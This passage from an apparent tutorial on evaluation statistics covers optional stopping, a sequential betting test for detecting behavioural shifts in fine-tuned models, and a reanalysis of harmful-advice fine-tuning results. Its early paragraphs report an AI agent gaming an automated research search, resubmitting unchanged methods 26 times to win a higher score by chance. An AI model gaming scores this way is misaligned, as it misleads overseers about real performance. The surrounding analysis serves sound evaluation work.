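- **Final test.** They then tested the chosen method with Petri, a tool that audits a model through simulated conversations. No result from Petri had influenced the choice.

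The chosen methods did better than the original models on almost every problem and conversation length in the Petri audits. The top method from the search also beat the original model on all ten problems in the hidden benchmark, which the researchers had not yet used to choose anything. This is good evidence that the improvements did not come just from picking the luckiest of 150 scores.

The sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best search score is biased upwards, which matters for their comparison with human researchers, who submitted one idea each time and could not refine it. In a separate experiment, an agent tried over 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the best reached an alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the released model. In that experiment the agent was trying to raise the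 Petri score itself, so the 65% is not a result from a held-out test.

The researchers judged that 39 of the 1,601 methods involved cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and it was one of these resubmissions. If each score has an independent error of 2 points, the best of five attempts with the same model will be about 2.3 points too high on average. People can inflate scores in the same way without intending to cheat, for instance by rerunning an evaluation only when the result is disappointing.

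### Looking at the results before the end

A developer who plans to collect 1,000 prompts may check the p-value after every 100 and stop as soon as it falls below 0.05. Even if the fine-tuning did nothing, this gives a significant result about 19% of the time. Two evenly spaced looks give 8%, five give 14% and 20 give 25%. With no limit on the number of looks, a significant result is certain eventually. The estimate will also be too large, because the developer stops when the results happen to be high.

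If the developer fixes the number of looks in advance, a stricter threshold at each look keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. For ten evenly spaced looks, the p-value must be below about 0.011 each time.

In principle, a developer using Bayesian analysis can stop testing at any time. If the prior matches the real spread of effects, at least 97.5% of the tests stopped at a 97.5% probability of improvement will reflect real improvements. But with a flat prior, the same stopping rule amounts to checking an ordinary p-value repeatedly, and it produces just as many false positives when there is no effect.

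Testing can also stop when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that ends a test when the 97% interval for a score is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 points, or when more data barely narrow it. In nine test settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, the software would have cut the number of trials by 57% to 97%. Scores from the shortened runs differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 points at most.

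An error of 2.2 points is acceptable for a rough score, but it is more than half the effect in the invented example. A developer comparing two models should therefore apply the rule to the difference between their scores and set a narrower target. Pilditch designed the software to require much more precision when a measured rate is below 1%, mainly to avoid missing rare successes at dangerous tasks.

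### Betting that the model has changed

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that a developer can check after every prompt without raising the false-positive rate. The test works like a series of bets, starting with $1, that two models behave differently. If the models behave the same, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, so a large profit is evidence of a change.

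The test compares a baseline model with a current one:

1. Both models answer a new prompt, and a scoring program rates each reply from 0 to 1, for instance for toxicity. Call the baseline's score *b* and the current model's score *b*′.
2. A small neural network, φ, places the bet. It has learned from earlier pairs to give higher numbers to scores typical of the baseline and lower numbers to scores typical of the current model. Its output always stays between −½ and ½.
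3. The gambler's money is multiplied by

$$S = \frac{1 + \varphi(b) - \varphi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

4. If the gambler has at least $20, the test stops and reports a change. Otherwise the network learns from the new pair, and the next prompt follows.

The order matters, because the network has to place each bet before it learns from that pair.

The tolerance, ε, is the amount of change the user is willing to accept. With a tolerance of zero, the null hypothesis is that the two models' scores have the same distribution. Then φ(*b*) and φ(*b*′) have the same average, so the multiplier averages 1. With a larger tolerance, the average gap between φ(*b*) and φ(*b*′) under the null hypothesis can be as large as ε for the best possible network. The top of the fraction then averages at most 1 + ε, so dividing by *e*^ε, which is at least 1 + ε, keeps the multiplier's average at or below 1.

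Under the null hypothesis, the gambler's expected money never exceeds $1, whenever the gambler decides to stop. If there were more than a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, a gambler who stopped at $20 would expect to have more than $1, which is impossible. A developer who declares a change only when the money reaches $20 therefore keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5%, however often they check the results. This result is called Ville's inequality. For a different error rate α, the target is 1/α dollars.

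In the invented example, a simple fixed bet could multiply the money by 1.2 whenever only the base model fails, and by 0.8 whenever only the fine-tuned model fails. After all 1,000 prompts, the gambler would have

$$1.2^{110} \times 0.8^{70} \approx \$84$$

That is well over $20, so the test detects a change. But the evidence is weaker than in the ordinary analysis, because the probability of reaching $84 if nothing changed is at most 1/84, or 0.012, compared with the ordinary p-value of 0.003. The evidence is weaker because the betting test allows stopping at any time. A network that had to learn how to bet would probably end with less than $84.

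Richter and colleagues first tried the test with zero tolerance. They fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training, saved ten versions of each, and compared the toxicity of each version's replies with the original's. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least changed versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and needed fewer prompts for larger changes. When they compared each original model with itself, the false positive rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

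They then fine-tuned five versions of Llama, each on a different group of ordinary tasks, such as translation or writing code. All five gave more toxic replies on average. With a tolerance of 0.0038, the difference they had measured between two sampling settings of the same model, the test detected the change in all five versions every time. With a much larger tolerance, it detected none. For one version, 3 of 24 tests reported a change although the tolerance was above the estimated true difference. That is more than 5%, but it could be chance, or the estimate could be slightly wrong.

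Choosing the tolerance is harder than choosing a margin in percentage points. In the invented example, the best possible bet gains only about 0.45% per prompt on average. A tolerance above 0.0045 would cancel that gain, and the test would probably never detect the change, even though the failure rates differ by 4 percentage points (0.04). A developer should try a tolerance on models with known differences before relying on a result of "no change".

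The test also uses the whole distribution of scores, so it can detect a change even when the average stays the same. It is not designed to find behaviour that appears only in response to rare triggers, and it needs a scoring program that works for the behaviour being tested. It is best used as a low-effort first check, followed by a full evaluation if it detects a change. The 5% guarantee applies to one audit, so a developer who audits 20 successive versions must again allow for 20 tests.

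### What a series of doses adds

Related experiments can also make a weak result more convincing. In Kaplan's experiment with reasoning off, the Qwen model trained on 25% harmful advice gave answers on self-interest that were 4.7 points worse than the control's. The 90% interval ran from 9.2 points worse to 0.3 points better, so Kaplan reports that the experiment detected no change but could not rule out one of 5 points.

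This reanalysis is my own calculation from Kaplan's published figures. Kaplan gives a minimum detectable effect of 8.0 points for this comparison, which implies a standard error of about 2.9. The p-value is about 0.10. With a slab of width 5, the Bayes factor for zero effect is 0.73, so a 50% prior probability of zero effect (the spike) falls only to 42%. We cannot tell from this result alone whether there was an effect.

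The deteriorations at the higher doses were 15.0 points at 50% harmful advice, 30.4 at 75%, 36.1 at 90% and 42.9 at 100%. It would be surprising if 25% harmful advice had exactly no effect when 50% caused a 15-point deterioration. The expected effect at 25% depends on the shape of the trend. The table shows what three simple curves, fitted only to the four higher doses, predict for 25%.

| Assumed shape of the trend | Predicted deterioration at 25% (points) |
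|---|---|
| Straight line starting from zero | 10.1 |
| Curve that rises slowly at first (dose to the power 1.5) | 5.4 |
| Straight line that need not start from zero | 1.8 |

All three predict some deterioration, and the observed 4.7 points is within two standard errors of each prediction. A slab centred on 5.4 points with a width of 4 roughly covers these predictions. Using it lowers the Bayes factor for zero effect from 0.73 to 0.45, so a 50% prior probability on the spike at zero becomes a posterior probability of 31%.

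The trend also changes how large a spike is reasonable, because the spike now stands for the belief that the effect has a threshold somewhere above 25%. Someone who initially gave such a threshold a 10% probability would finish with about 5%, and would conclude that this dose probably made the model slightly worse. Thresholds do occur, since the same models showed hardly any deterioration below 90% harmful advice when they reasoned before answering. But the 25% dose had clearly changed the model's direct answers in some way, because with reasoning off the model gave harmful answers to 8% of the held-out medical questions, while the control gave none.

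Kaplan compared all five doses with the same control, so the results are not five independent pieces of evidence. If the control did unusually well by chance, every measured deterioration is too large by the same amount, and so are the predictions in the table. There is some reason to suspect this, because with reasoning off, the control gave aligned answers 87.8% of the time and the unmodified model 82.8%. That gain was no longer distinguishable from noise when Kaplan excluded ambiguous replies. The model trained on 25% harmful advice gave aligned answers about 83% of the time, almost the same as the unmodified model.

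If the control's score was 5 points too high, the deterioration at 25% harmful advice would disappear, while the one at 100% would still be about 38 points. The trend is strong evidence that harmful advice makes the model more self-interested, but much weaker evidence that a 25% share is enough. Most doses also had only one training run, and Llama's two fine-tunes on entirely harmful advice differed by 5 points, which is more than the effect at 25%. Training the control again with several new seeds would show how much of the 4.7 points was due to chance.
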